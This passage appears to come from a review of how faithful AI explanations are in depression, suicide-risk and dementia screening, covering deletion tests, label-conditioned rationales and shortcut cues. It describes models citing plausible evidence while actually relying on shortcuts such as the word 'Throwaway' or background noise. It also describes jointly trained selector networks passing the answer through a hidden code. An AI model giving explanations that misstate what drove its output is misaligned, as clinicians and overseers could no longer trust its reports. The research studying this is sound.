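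The study did not collect explanations, but its results are a reason for caution about rationales that cite later findings. Suppose a patient reports chest pain, and the model rates her urgency as 2. Several turns later, the nurse measures a low oxygen level, and the model again answers 2, citing the oxygen level. This is a medically sensible reason, but the model had given the same rating before the oxygen level was measured. The reading may have made the model more certain, or it may have had no effect.

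A tester could compare the rating's probability just before and just after the oxygen reading appears in the text, then replace the reading with a normal one and compare again. If the probability doesn't change in either test, the reading probably didn't drive the rating, even though the model cited it.

The counselling referral comes first in the clinic's note, like a chief complaint, so its position might affect the score as well as its content. When Srirag and colleagues moved the chief complaint to the end of the interview, the models' final agreement was about the same as with the original order. The clinic could likewise put the referral sentence last and see whether the average score stays near 0.82. If it does, the effect comes from the sentence's content, not its position.

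### How screening differs from an exam

Jiang and colleagues looked for ways to measure six aspects of clinical reasoning and found the least coverage for faithfulness. The only clinical test of faithfulness they found was the redaction study by Afolabi and colleagues. They recommend testing faithfulness by changing the input, separately from any score for the quality of the written reasoning. They also cite evidence that a leading model's accuracy on exam questions only weakly predicts its accuracy on real cases, and that models can rank differently on the two.

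An exam question has one correct option and normally includes enough information to find it. The model also gets a list of possible answers. MedQA has been public since 2020, so a model may have memorized a question in training and may give the same answer after someone deletes the evidence.

An intake note may not contain enough information to decide whether poor sleep is a sign of depression or the result of a noisy flatmate or a new baby. Many scores could therefore fall near the threshold, so flip rates would be a poor guide and the clinic should rely mainly on average scores.

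Most people screened don't have the condition, so an overall result can be misleading. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 notes, of which 900 have low scores. Deleting the cited evidence changes the label for 30% of the high-scoring notes and 1% of the low-scoring ones. The overall rate is (30 + 9) / 1,000 = 3.9%, which hides the large difference between the two groups, so the clinic should report their rates separately.

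Low scores also need a different test, because the explanation is often that something is missing. If the rationale is "There is no sign of lost interest", the clinic has no phrase to delete, but it can add "Has stopped going to choir, which she used to love" and see whether the score rises more than it does after adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. If the score doesn't rise, the absence of lost interest probably wasn't what kept it low.

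## Suicide-risk and depression screening: agreement with experts' highlights

Mental-health researchers usually ask clinicians or clinical trainees to mark the phrases that support each label, and then measure how well the model's phrases match. Precision is the share of the model's phrases that match an expert's, recall is the share of the expert's phrases that the model found, and F1 combines the two. These researchers rarely delete the cited evidence and rerun the model.

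This comparison measures plausibility. It can give a perfect score to an explanation that leaves out the main cause of the prediction, as a small example shows. Suppose two models score the risk of depression in this invented post:

> Throwaway account. I haven't slept properly in weeks and nothing is fun anymore.

A clinician marks "haven't slept properly in weeks" and "nothing is fun anymore". Both models return a score of 0.90 and highlight exactly those two phrases, so both have a precision, recall and F1 of 1. Someone then edits the post and runs the models again:

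| Version of the post | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full post | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the two highlighted phrases | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Without "Throwaway" | 0.38 | 0.89 |

Model B relied on the symptoms, while model A relied mostly on "Throwaway", perhaps because people who posted from throwaway accounts in its training data were often depressed. Comparing their highlights with the clinician's doesn't distinguish the two models. If model A had highlighted "Throwaway" instead, its explanation would have been more faithful, but its F1 would have fallen from 1 to 0.

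### The CLPsych 2024 shared task

*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to find evidence of suicide risk in Reddit posts. The organisers chose 125 people who had written 162 posts between them in r/SuicideWatch, a forum about suicidal thoughts. In an earlier project, experts had rated 13 of these people as low risk, 74 as moderate and 38 as severe. Two graduate students in clinical psychology, who knew the ratings, then highlighted the phrases that supported each rating. Both students marked the same 13 posts, and their highlights in those posts agreed closely (an F1 of 0.96, counting partial overlaps).

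Fifteen teams submitted results. They received the posts, the risk levels and one worked example, and had to return highlights, a written summary of the evidence, or both. The organisers banned commercial services to protect the people who wrote the posts, so the teams ran open models themselves.

The organisers scored the highlights with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words and so gives credit for similar wording as well as exact matches:

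recall = (1 / number of expert phrases) × Σ (similarity of each expert phrase to the closest system phrase)

Precision works the same way in reverse. Length-weighted recall penalises systems that highlight more text than the experts did. If a system's highlights are twice as long as the experts', its recall is halved. The table shows the three teams with the highest recall and three others that used different methods.

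| Team | Source of the highlights | Recall | Precision | Length-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SophiaADS | Classifiers for suicidal and negative sentences, plus a language model | 0.944 | 0.906 | 0.489 |
| UoS NLP | Language model with chain of thought | 0.943 | 0.916 | 0.527 |
| UniBuc Archaeology | Language model | 0.939 | 0.890 | 0.390 |
| UZH_CLyp | Language model told to act as a therapist | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.742 |
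| SCALAR-NITK | Attention weights | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.784 |
| INF@UoS | SHAP scores for a risk classifier | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.630 |

The top three teams' recall fell by about half or more when the organisers weighted it by length, which suggests that these teams typically highlighted at least twice as much text as the experts. Another team, MHNLP, had a recall of 0.910 but a length-weighted recall of 0.197.

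A recall of 0.94 is also hard to judge, because fourteen of the fifteen teams scored between 0.85 and 0.944 and the overview gives no score for random phrases. In a forum about suicidal thoughts, a random sentence may often resemble something an expert marked.

The bigger problem for faithfulness is that the organisers supplied the risk level. The systems did not have to predict it, so their highlights justify someone else's answer and can't show why a model would have given it. Some teams relied heavily on the level. One showed it to the model, kept the outputs that fitted it best and fed them back in as extra knowledge. Another chose its prompt according to the level. Chim and colleagues say that the task supports no claims about what explains suicidal risk, and they hope later work will establish causal links.

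The INF@UoS team came closest to explaining a real prediction. Preiss and Chen (2024), in *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, trained their own classifier to assign one of four risk levels and used SHAP to find the phrases that contributed to its predictions. The classifier was right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The team's recall in the table is low partly because the team submitted only the phrases it had used in its summaries, which left 21 posts with no highlights. Recall was 0.958 for the 111 people whose highlights were complete, although Preiss and Chen warn against comparing that figure with other teams' results.

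Even these highlights only loosely reflect what drove the classifier's predictions. Preiss and Chen joined nearby phrases, dropped those with only one meaningful word, and kept the longest ones instead of those with the highest SHAP scores. They also added descriptions such as "High emotional sadness" to the start of each post before classifying it. Those words could have influenced the prediction, but a highlight in the original post can't show that. The study does not report rerunning the classifier without the highlighted phrases.

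### Justifying a supplied label

The same difficulty arises whenever whoever writes an explanation already knows which answer to defend. Suppose the clinic gives a language model the student's note and asks which phrases show that she is at high risk of depression. The model will probably choose her early waking and giving up choir. If the clinic asks why she is at low risk, it will probably choose "Eating normally" and "Denies thoughts of self-harm". Both sets of quotations would be accurate, and a clinician might accept either, but the model would not have scored the note for either request.

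A clinic can easily check a supplier's system by swapping the label like this. If the highlights change to fit whatever label the clinic supplies, they show which phrases could support that label, but not what produced the original score.

Researchers have also trained models on explanations written to fit a given label, including in work on dementia. In *MentaLLaMA*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a set of 105,000 examples from ten collections of social media posts and text messages, covering depression, stress, loneliness and other subjects. The collections had labels but no detailed explanations, so the researchers asked ChatGPT to write them, giving it each post, its label and some explanations by experts. Each example gives the label first, then the word "Reasoning" and the explanation. The researchers used these examples to train versions of Llama 2, which they called MentaLLaMA.

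ChatGPT's responses sometimes disputed the label instead of justifying it. For example, it responded that the label "PTSD" was wrong for a post about when to take a pregnancy test. Experts checked such cases and corrected them where necessary. ChatGPT agreed with the label more than 90% of the time in seven of the ten collections. It agreed less than 70% of the time in the collection that contained this post, where an automatic method had assigned the labels.

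To check consistency, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the label from the explanation alone, and its F1 was above 0.935 on every collection. The test can catch an explanation that argues for the wrong label, but a writer who knows the label can easily pass by arguing for it. Explanations written with the label also resembled the experts' explanations more than those ChatGPT wrote from the post alone. Supplying the label therefore made the explanations more plausible, but they still contained no information about how any classifier had reached the label.

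MentaLLaMA predicts the label itself and then explains it. Three specialists rated 200 of its explanations, which averaged above 2.2 out of 3 for consistency, reliability, professional quality and overall quality. But MentaLLaMA learned to explain from text that ChatGPT generated to justify other people's labels. If it picks up a shortcut such as "Throwaway", that training doesn't teach it to mention the shortcut. Its explanations could still be faithful in many cases, and a deletion test could check this.

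### Agreement under the name of faithfulness

For *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025), mental health professionals marked the signs of depression in 1,017 social media posts and linked each post to one or more of 12 symptoms, such as poor sleep or hopelessness. The researchers then asked three models, without giving them the posts' labels, whether each post showed signs of depression and, if so, which phrases and symptoms indicated it. Some prompts included symptom definitions and four worked examples.

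| Model | Worked examples | Expert phrases found | Symptom F1 | Coherence (out of 5) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.93 | 0.700 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.94 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.99 | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.93 | 0.717 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.95 | 0.670 |

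Gemini has no result for the setting without examples because its answers did not follow the required format. The combined score gives 30% of the weight to the expert phrases, 40% to symptoms and 30% to coherence. GPT-4.1 rated the coherence of every explanation, including its own, and gave all the models nearly full marks. Coherence therefore adds almost 0.3 to every combined score and contributes little to the differences between models.

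Bolegave and Bhattacharya call the share of the experts' phrases that a model found "faithfulness", meaning faithfulness to the evidence in the post. In the terms used here, that share measures plausibility. They did not test whether any of the phrases affected the models' answers. Claude may have scored 0.464 because it overlooked evidence, or because it accurately reported the phrases it based its answer on, which were fewer than the experts marked.

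The measure also ignores precision, so an explanation that quoted the whole post would score 1. In one published example, the experts marked five phrases in a short post about struggling to function, and GPT-4.1's explanation covered all five by quoting everything except one question. Bolegave and Bhattacharya suggest that GPT-4.1 found more expert phrases without worked examples than with them because its explanations were longer.

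### Attention and experts' phrases

Low agreement is also hard to interpret. *WellDunn* (Mohammadi, Raff and colleagues, 2024) compared models' attention weights with phrases that experts had marked in 3,092 Reddit posts. The labels were aspects of wellness (physical, social, intellectual and vocational, or spiritual and emotional), so the task is related to depression screening but not the same. For each post, the researchers took the four tokens with the most attention and checked whether they overlapped with the expert's phrases by at least 50%.

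No model passed this check on more than 28% of posts. RoBERTa's pass rate was 0%, although it was among the most accurate models. The Matthews correlation between its predictions and the right labels was 0.80 (0 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Two larger models, LLaMA and MedAlpaca, also had pass rates of 0%. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the models may be making correct predictions for the wrong reasons.

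That is possible, but attention weights are weak evidence of what drove a prediction, as the dispute over them showed. The threshold may also be too strict. The experts' explanations averaged about 25 tokens, so if a model had to cover half of the expert's words, four tokens would almost never be enough. When the researchers trained XLNet with a different method that let it decline uncertain cases, its overlap rose from 3% to 23%, but its Matthews correlation barely changed (0.78 to 0.80). Because the overlap score can change so much without a matching change in accuracy, it is a poor basis for judging whether a classifier uses sound evidence. Deleting the experts' phrases would be a more direct test.

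### Systems that predict the risk themselves

A newer competition requires systems to predict the risk level as well as find the evidence. Its organisers at IEEE BigData (2026) complain that most models predict risk "without showing the evidence behind their decisions". The data are 1,635 labelled posts by 153 people in r/SuicideWatch, according to *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026). The four risk levels are "indicator" (no explicit mention of suicide), "ideation" (suicidal thoughts without a plan), "behavior" (self-harm or a plan) and "attempt".

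The competition still scores the evidence by its overlap with annotators' phrases, and its rules don't require the evidence to be connected to the prediction. Feng and colleagues averaged ten fine-tuned models to predict the level and used five others to extract the phrases, keeping any phrase that at least two produced. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Prediction*, used a separate classifier to choose phrases near words related to suicide. Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, came third of 53 teams on the public leaderboard with seven models that extracted evidence after being given the predicted level. Their highlights are therefore label-conditioned too, although the system at least predicted the label itself.

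According to Shelat and colleagues, the annotators also chose the level first and then marked the words that supported it. They marked nothing in 588 of the 611 posts at the lowest level, and a system gets a full score on each of those 588 posts if it returns no evidence. A system that never returned evidence would therefore score about 0.36 on the labelled posts (588 / 1,635), compared with 0.80 for Shelat and colleagues' system on the leaderboard posts.

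Hu and colleagues and Shelat and colleagues both delete all the evidence when their systems predict the lowest risk level. This helps their scores but could be dangerous in a clinic. In cross-validation, Hu and colleagues' system wrongly gave the lowest level to 37 posts. A reviewer would see no highlights on those posts, even if the phrase classifier had found a warning sign.

Few studies from 2026 seem to have deleted or edited a mental-health classifier's highlighted phrases to see whether its prediction changed. The closest result comes from Shelat and colleagues, who added a layer of named clinical concepts to a risk model. The model's F1 was 0.7358 with the concepts and 0.7403 with all of them set to zero, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The model also had a route from the text to the prediction that bypassed the concepts, and apparently it could predict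 about as well without them. Listing the concepts as reasons would have looked informative even though they made no measurable difference to the overall score. Individual predictions may still have changed when the concepts were set to zero.

The highlights did affect a few predictions in the system that Shelat and colleagues submitted. Its rules could raise a post's predicted risk level if the highlighted text described a completed act. Restricting the rules to that text corrected the predictions for seven posts and made one correct prediction wrong.

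Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Interpreting Topic Representation in Suicide Ideation Detection Models*, looked inside classifiers for patterns that correspond to risk factors. They measured how distinct each pattern was, but not whether it influenced the prediction. Their study also raises the concern that hopelessness and relationship problems are so common in the training posts labelled suicidal that a classifier may treat them as sufficient evidence and ignore the context. Agreement with experts would not reveal this problem, because the classifier could faithfully highlight "hopeless" and a clinician would probably approve, even if the rest of the post made clear that the writer had recovered.

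A deletion test would take little extra work, because the teams already have a predicted level and a set of phrases for each post, and Feng and colleagues' models give a probability for each level. Agreement may be a better guide here than in depression screening, because the definitions of the higher levels depend on explicit statements. If the highlighted phrase is a post's only suicidal statement, deleting it should lower the level that any competent system predicts.

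### The case for expert agreement

Expert agreement is still worth measuring, because whether an explanation or highlight is faithful does not determine whether it is useful to a clinician. If a post mentions a suicide plan, the reviewer needs to see it whether or not it affected the score. Recall against experts' phrases measures how often a system finds such statements, which a deletion test does not. Chim and colleagues similarly describe the purpose as giving clinical experts information they would not otherwise have, which the experts would review themselves.

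Comparison with experts also reveals bad evidence. Preiss and Chen checked 136 of their highlights by hand and judged that 6% had no bearing on suicide risk and another 5% were too short to mean much. The specialists who rated MentaLLaMA's explanations had to check them for symptoms that were not in the post. Errors like these waste reviewers' time or mislead them, even if the phrase influenced the model.

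Disagreement between an attribution method and clinicians can also help researchers find shortcuts the model may be using. If the method repeatedly highlights "Throwaway" and clinicians never do, researchers should delete the word and check whether the model's score changes.

The experts' phrases are not a fixed standard, however. Shelat and colleagues found 163 pairs of nearly identical posts in the competition data, and in about one pair in 15, annotators had given the two posts different risk levels. The annotators' manual also doesn't define which words count as evidence. When Shelat and colleagues gave a model a general description of evidence and asked it to find matching passages, it scored 0.48, while a model trained on the annotators' own highlights scored 0.78. Much of a high score may therefore come from learning how a particular group of annotators marks text, so a clinic should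 compare a system's highlights with those of its own staff.

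## Dementia screening from speech

In dementia screening, researchers have run the deletion test that is mostly missing from work on depression and suicide risk, but only on small classifiers. For the large models that write explanations, they have mainly measured accuracy and asked clinicians to rate those explanations.

The usual task is to describe a drawing called the Cookie Theft. A boy on a tipping stool reaches for a cookie jar, with a girl nearby, while their mother washes dishes at an overflowing sink. A clinician records the description, someone or some software transcribes it, and a model classifies the transcript, the recording or both. Here is an invented example:

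> Well, she's, uh, doing the dishes, and it's running over. And he's up there getting something out of the thing.

The speaker hesitates, uses vague words ("something", "the thing") and leaves out the girl and the stool. All of these are more common in people with dementia, but many healthy people also hesitate when someone is recording them.

### Small datasets and shortcuts

ADReSS, a common benchmark, contains descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture from 156 people, half of them with dementia. Its test set has 48 transcripts, so each one is worth 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. An accuracy of 83% has a margin of error of about 11 points. A model trained on only the other 108 transcripts could treat a word as a sign of dementia just because a few patients happened to use it.

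The two groups can also differ in ways that no highlighted phrase would show. *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues, 2026) used ADReSSo, a related dataset of 237 people. In the training data, recordings of people with cognitive impairment were longer than those of healthy people (87 seconds against 69, on average) but contained fewer words (83 against 114). Slow speech is a real sign of dementia, but a model that relied on transcript length could still highlight a phrase like "the thing" as its evidence.

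A model can predict the diagnosis even from parts of a recording where nobody is speaking. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a speech model on only the silences in the Pitt corpus, the source of the ADReSS recordings. It was 98.9% accurate, apparently because background noise differed between the recordings of patients and those of healthy people. After the researchers reduced the noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on the silences fell to 63.1%. Accuracy was 56.7% on the silences in ADReSS, whose organisers had cleaned the recordings in a similar way.

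One model's success at classifying silence doesn't prove that a model trained on speech uses the same clue, so Liu and colleagues trained another model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' voices. It still identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% on a Mandarin dataset. An explanation that cited only the participants' hesitations would have left out an important clue that was also present in the interviewers' audio.

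The problem extends beyond dementia. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) examined five other clinical speech datasets and found that classifiers often did as well with only the silences as with full recordings. On a set of depression interviews, one type of classifier had an F1 of 0.74 whether it received the whole recording, only the silences or only the first second.

### Word scores that failed the test

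In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) studied a classifier that takes ADReSS transcripts as input, so it has no access to background noise. It is a version of BERT, a small language model. It receives the transcript followed by "Patient has diagnosis" and a blank, and predicts the missing word. "Healthy" counts as one answer, and "dementia", "alzheimer's", "disfluent" and "disordered" all count as the other. They trained the classifier five times with different random seeds, using ADReSS and 105 longer interviews.

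Its average accuracy on the 48 test transcripts was 82.9%. Two ordinary BERT classifiers, one with the same prompt text and one without it, both averaged 80.8%, which amounts to one fewer transcript classified correctly.

BERT doesn't write explanations, so the study tested attribution highlights. Integrated gradients scored each word by how much it supported "dementia". The highest-scoring words included "reach", "out", "something", "anything", "cookies" and "well", which are mostly words for describing the picture and conversational words. "Something" might be a sensible clue, since vague words are a sign of dementia. But "uh" counted slightly against dementia, as did "XX", which seems to be a transcription code.

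The scores were also unstable. The average for "cookies" was 0.11, but its standard deviation across the five training runs was 0.19. When the researchers checked 20 of the most influential words with SHAP, the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect for only 11. SHAP also gave "reach" a positive score and "reaching" a negative one.

In the deletion test, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde masked the words that most strongly supported "dementia", which should lower the predicted probability of dementia. In an insertion test, they restored such words to a masked transcript, which should raise it. The table shows the average fall after deletion and the average rise after insertion, so positive numbers suggest that the highlighted words influenced the prediction.

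| Model | Test | Top 5% of words | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in-the-blank BERT | Deletion | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| Fill-in-the-blank BERT | Insertion | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Ordinary BERT | Deletion | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary BERT | Insertion | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Ordinary BERT with prompt text | Deletion | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Ordinary BERT with prompt text | Insertion | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

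Deleting the fill-in-the-blank model's top words barely changed its predictions, and restoring them made the model rate dementia as less likely. The ordinary classifiers did better when their top words were restored. Their deletion results were less convincing, because most of the effects were no larger than the variation between training runs. The prompt text can't explain the fill-in-the-blank model's poor results, because one of the ordinary classifiers used the same text.

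The paper describes insertion as masking the top words and then restoring them. That would just reverse the deletion and give the same numbers, so the insertion test presumably started with more of the transcript masked.

Deleting words is also a problem in dementia screening because it makes a description sound emptier, and an empty description is a sign of dementia. When the researchers masked the half of the words with the largest scores in either direction, the predicted probability of dementia rose by 0.18 for the fill-in-the-blank model and by 0.33 and 0.39 for the other two. They think this is because many of those words had counted against dementia. Masking random words might have had a similar effect, but they report no such control. Masking words that supported "dementia" should lower the probability, but the emptier description could raise it and hide some of those words' influence.

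Even so, a clinician shouldn't treat the fill-in-the-blank model's highlights as the reasons for its predictions. Whether a large language model would quote the right phrases when asked is a separate question.

### Rationales from a teacher that knew the diagnosis

*Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* (Wang, Rezaii and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can write reasons for their answers, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts both audio and text. When the model had no training for the task, its answers on ADReSS were no better than chance (an AUC of 0.476), but a small classifier using its internal activations had an AUC of 0.889. On LEADS, a dataset from a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease, the AUC was 0.770 for the model's answers and 0.944 for the classifier.

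The activations therefore contained useful information that the model's answers didn't reflect. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the small classifier learned from labelled examples and the untrained model had none. Still, a service that took its score from the activations and its explanation from the model's text could explain a different judgement from the one it reported.

Wang and colleagues used example rationales from Gemini 3.5 Flash to teach Qwen to write its own. They gave Gemini each transcript with the correct diagnosis and told it to justify the diagnosis without contradicting or mentioning it. As a check, they trained their system with these rationales on LEADS, and it separated impaired from healthy people perfectly (AUC 1.00).

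Wang and colleagues interpret the perfect score as a sign that the rationales were consistent with the labels. They were, but Gemini's instructions made this almost inevitable, as ChatGPT's did for its explanations of mental-health labels. To get a perfect score, a classifier only has to tell criticism of the speaker from praise. When the model wrote its own rationales without being given the diagnosis, the system's AUC on LEADS was 0.913, lower than the 0.944 from activations without any rationale.

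According to the study, models can produce hallucinated and inconsistent rationales, though it doesn't report how often. One possible cause is that Gemini received only the transcripts from LEADS, to protect patients' privacy, so any comment it made about a speaker's tone of voice would not have been based on a recording.

The study also estimates how reliable each kind of evidence is, such as repeated words, by calculating how often predictions were correct when their rationales mentioned it. Among the common kinds, repetition and self-correction were the most reliable and narrative coherence was the least. The researchers suggest that the models use local speech patterns more reliably than the overall story.

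Identifying what the model used requires a different experiment. Suppose ten rationales mention repetition and nine of the ten predictions are correct. Repetition would be 90% reliable by this measure even if removing every repeated word left all ten predictions unchanged. The measure could still help a clinic decide which predictions to double-check.

Rationales don't consistently make models more accurate. When Taherinezhad and colleagues added them to the worked examples in their prompts, Llama 8B's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.76, but Llama 3B's best F1 was lower with rationales (0.66) than without them (0.73).

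### Systems that learn to name cues

Some newer systems learn to mention particular signs of dementia. For Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADReasoner*, software measured 12 cues in each recording, including pauses, speech rate and how specific the vocabulary was. GPT-5.4 then wrote reasoning based on the cues, again with the diagnosis in front of it. After learning from these examples, the ADReasoner model practised on recordings and earned a reward for each response. Apart from some adjustments to stabilise training, the formula was

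reward = 0.50 × correct label + 0.25 × reasoning + 0.15 × consistency + 0.10 × correct format

Half of the reasoning score depends on how similar ADReasoner's reasoning is to GPT-5.4's text, and the other half on the share of GPT-5.4's cues that ADReasoner also mentions. A separate classifier measures consistency by estimating how well the reasoning supports the label.

ADReasoner could earn the full reward even if its label came from something other than its written reasoning. It gets the same credit for mentioning long pauses whether or not they affected the diagnosis. The reasoning could influence the label because it is written first, but earlier experiments on chains of thought found that the answer was often already determined before the model started writing.

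The rewards for reasoning and consistency made ADReasoner's text agree with its labels more often, raising the consistency score from 85.4% to 90.9%. Accuracy on 109 Pitt recordings rose only from 79.5% to 81.1%, a gain of about two recordings. Background noise was probably less of a problem than in the earlier Pitt experiments. A type of classifier that had reached 97.2% on the full recordings scored 74.9% here, which suggests that the researchers had cleaned the audio. Human reviewers gave ADReasoner's reasoning 4.15 out of 5, the highest score of the eight models, but they rated its quality and did not assess whether it matched the model's computation.

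*Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces its diagnosis and explanation from separate parts of the same model. The system makes the diagnosis from the activations at the last input token, before the model has written anything, so the explanation can't have influenced it. The explanation might still describe the diagnosis accurately, since the two parts share most of the network. But the model is trained only to predict the correct labels and to imitate explanations that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote when given those labels, not to report what drove its diagnosis.

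Training on explanations as well as labels raised the average accuracy of one version from 62.2% to 66.6%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the added training encouraged the model to attend to relevant features of speech. A second version, built on a different speech model, improved only from 60.0% to 60.2%. Higher accuracy wouldn't show that the features in a particular explanation had determined the model's diagnosis.

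Neurologists rated 327 of the system's explanations for "evidence faithfulness" and gave them an average of 4.71 out of 5. In this study, the term means that the recording supports the explanation's statements, so an explanation can get a high rating even if the system's diagnosis depended on something else. *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026) also measures plausibility. Eight speech-language pathologists rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations of ten picture descriptions after seeing each speaker's diagnosis.

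Cui and colleagues published cases that the system got wrong. One participant with dementia-level impairment wrongly said that the mother was cooking and that a grandmother was handing something to her son. The system classified the participant as healthy and cited these mistakes as evidence of rich content. It classified a healthy participant as mildly impaired, citing ordinary expressions such as "old couple" and "that's it" among its reasons. A clinician with the transcript could spot both of the system's errors, but still wouldn't know whether the cited phrases had led to them.

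### What large models respond to

*Dementia Through Different Eyes* (Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing what large models respond to. GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 27 people without medical training judged whether each of 514 Cookie Theft descriptions came from a healthy person or someone with dementia. The researchers then used 38 yes-or-no features of the descriptions to predict the models' majority vote and the people's majority vote.

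Disfluencies, such as "uh", multiplied the odds that the models would vote for dementia by about 8.7, while a rich vocabulary reduced the odds to about a quarter. The features predicted the models' votes well but the people's votes poorly. These are correlations, however, and GPT-4o both identified the features and cast one of the models' votes. If it tended to identify disfluencies in descriptions it had already judged impaired, the association would look stronger than it was.

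The human participants' explanations didn't match the analysis well either. Participants most often said they had noticed repeated ideas and disfluencies, but neither significantly predicted the group's votes. The four features that did were vague language, short sentences, and mentions of the girl and the mother. Peled-Cohen and colleagues conclude that people may not rely on the cues they think they do. That may be true, but an analysis of majority votes can't show that any individual participant was mistaken. The study didn't compare the models' votes with explanations from the models.

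None of these studies changed a cue that a large model had cited and then checked whether the model's diagnosis changed, so they don't show whether large models' explanations of dementia predictions are faithful. They do give two reasons to doubt it. The models learn from rationales written to fit a known diagnosis, and the recordings can contain clues that no clinician would think to mention.

A direct test of an explanation would be fairly simple. If a model cites vague language in the invented description, a tester could replace "something out of the thing" with "cookies out of the jar" and see whether the probability of dementia falls. Replacing "doing the dishes" with "washing the dishes" would be a control, as it should make little difference. With a recording, the tester could shorten the pauses without changing the words, and separately replace the background noise with noise from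 a healthy person's session. If the new noise changes the diagnosis but the explanation mentions only pauses, the explanation is incomplete.

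## Methods for making explanations more faithful

A developer whose system fails a faithfulness test can try to make its explanations describe its predictions more accurately. It is often easier to change the system so that its predictions depend only on what the explanations include.

### Predicting only from selected phrases

In the rationale model of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, one network selects phrases and a second makes the prediction from those phrases alone. Developers train the two networks together, so the first learns to pick the phrases that most help the second (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025, *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*).

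The gain in faithfulness comes from the design, so it doesn't need to be measured. The second network never receives the deleted text, so for that network the highlights always have a sufficiency of exactly 0. If a supplier quotes this figure, a clinic can't use it to judge whether the highlights are useful, because useless highlights would get the same score.

The weak point is the selecting network, which reads everything. Suppose every note in a collection contains both "wakes at four" and "stopped going to choir", and the selector may pass on only one of them. Neither phrase distinguishes one patient from another. But because the networks train together, they can settle on a code:

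| Referral in the full note | Phrase passed on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling service | "wakes at four" | 0.90 |
| Self-referred | "stopped going to choir" | 0.10 |

The referral determines the score even though the second network never sees it. A clinician would see a high score beside a sensible phrase about sleep and have no reason to be suspicious. To detect the code, a tester can change only the referral and rerun the whole system. If the highlight and the score both change, the choice of phrase is probably passing on the answer.

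Brinner and Zarrieß also describe a remedy that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019. A third network learns to predict the label from the words left out of the highlights, and the selector learns to make it fail. In the example, the leftover words include the referral, so the third network would succeed until the selector moved the referral into the highlights. However, the same training also rewards short highlights, which discourages the selector from adding words. Short highlights can also lose context. A selector that passed on "thoughts of self-harm" without "Denies" would be worse than no selector, because it would reverse the meaning.

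Brinner and Zarrieß propose a method that leaves the original classifier unchanged. For each text, it searches for a set of words such that the classifier gives a high score to those words alone and a low score to the text without them. The method uses no second network with which the classifier could share a code. However, the search optimises almost exactly what deletion tests measure, so a good deletion score is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful. Neural networks also sometimes give confident answers to meaningless inputs, and the search could find such inputs. The method adds random noise and penalties to make this less likely.

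A clinic can imitate the two-network design with a commercial model by asking it for quotations in one conversation, then having it score only those quotations in a new one. Asking for the key phrases first in a single conversation doesn't have the same effect, because the model can still read the whole note. In an earlier experiment, that order also made some models' edits less faithful. A commercial model hasn't been jointly trained on the two steps, so it hasn't had that chance to develop a code, but the referral could still lead it to quote the gloomier phrases.

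### Training on better explanations

Developers can measure which words influence a model's answers and train it on explanations based on those words, since nobody can write down its true reasons for it to learn from. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2. They measured each word's influence by replacing it with "[REDACTED]", a method called occlusion, and used the most influential word as the explanation. They wrote the explanation in three styles: naming the word, copying the text with the word blanked out, and replacing the word to reverse the answer. For each style, they trained a separate model on 50,000 examples, mixed with 10,000 examples from Tulu's original training to preserve its other skills.

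An explanation passed the test if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer. The table gives the pass rates for the larger, 13-billion-parameter model before and after training.

| Style | Tweets (positive or negative) | Sentence pairs | News titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
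| Replace it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

With the smaller model included, training raised the pass rate in 15 of 18 comparisons. Many rates are still low, partly because one word is often not enough to change an answer. On tweets, the words Doi and colleagues chose by measurement passed only 30.4% of the time, so the trained model's 25.5% was close to the highest rate it could have learned from them.

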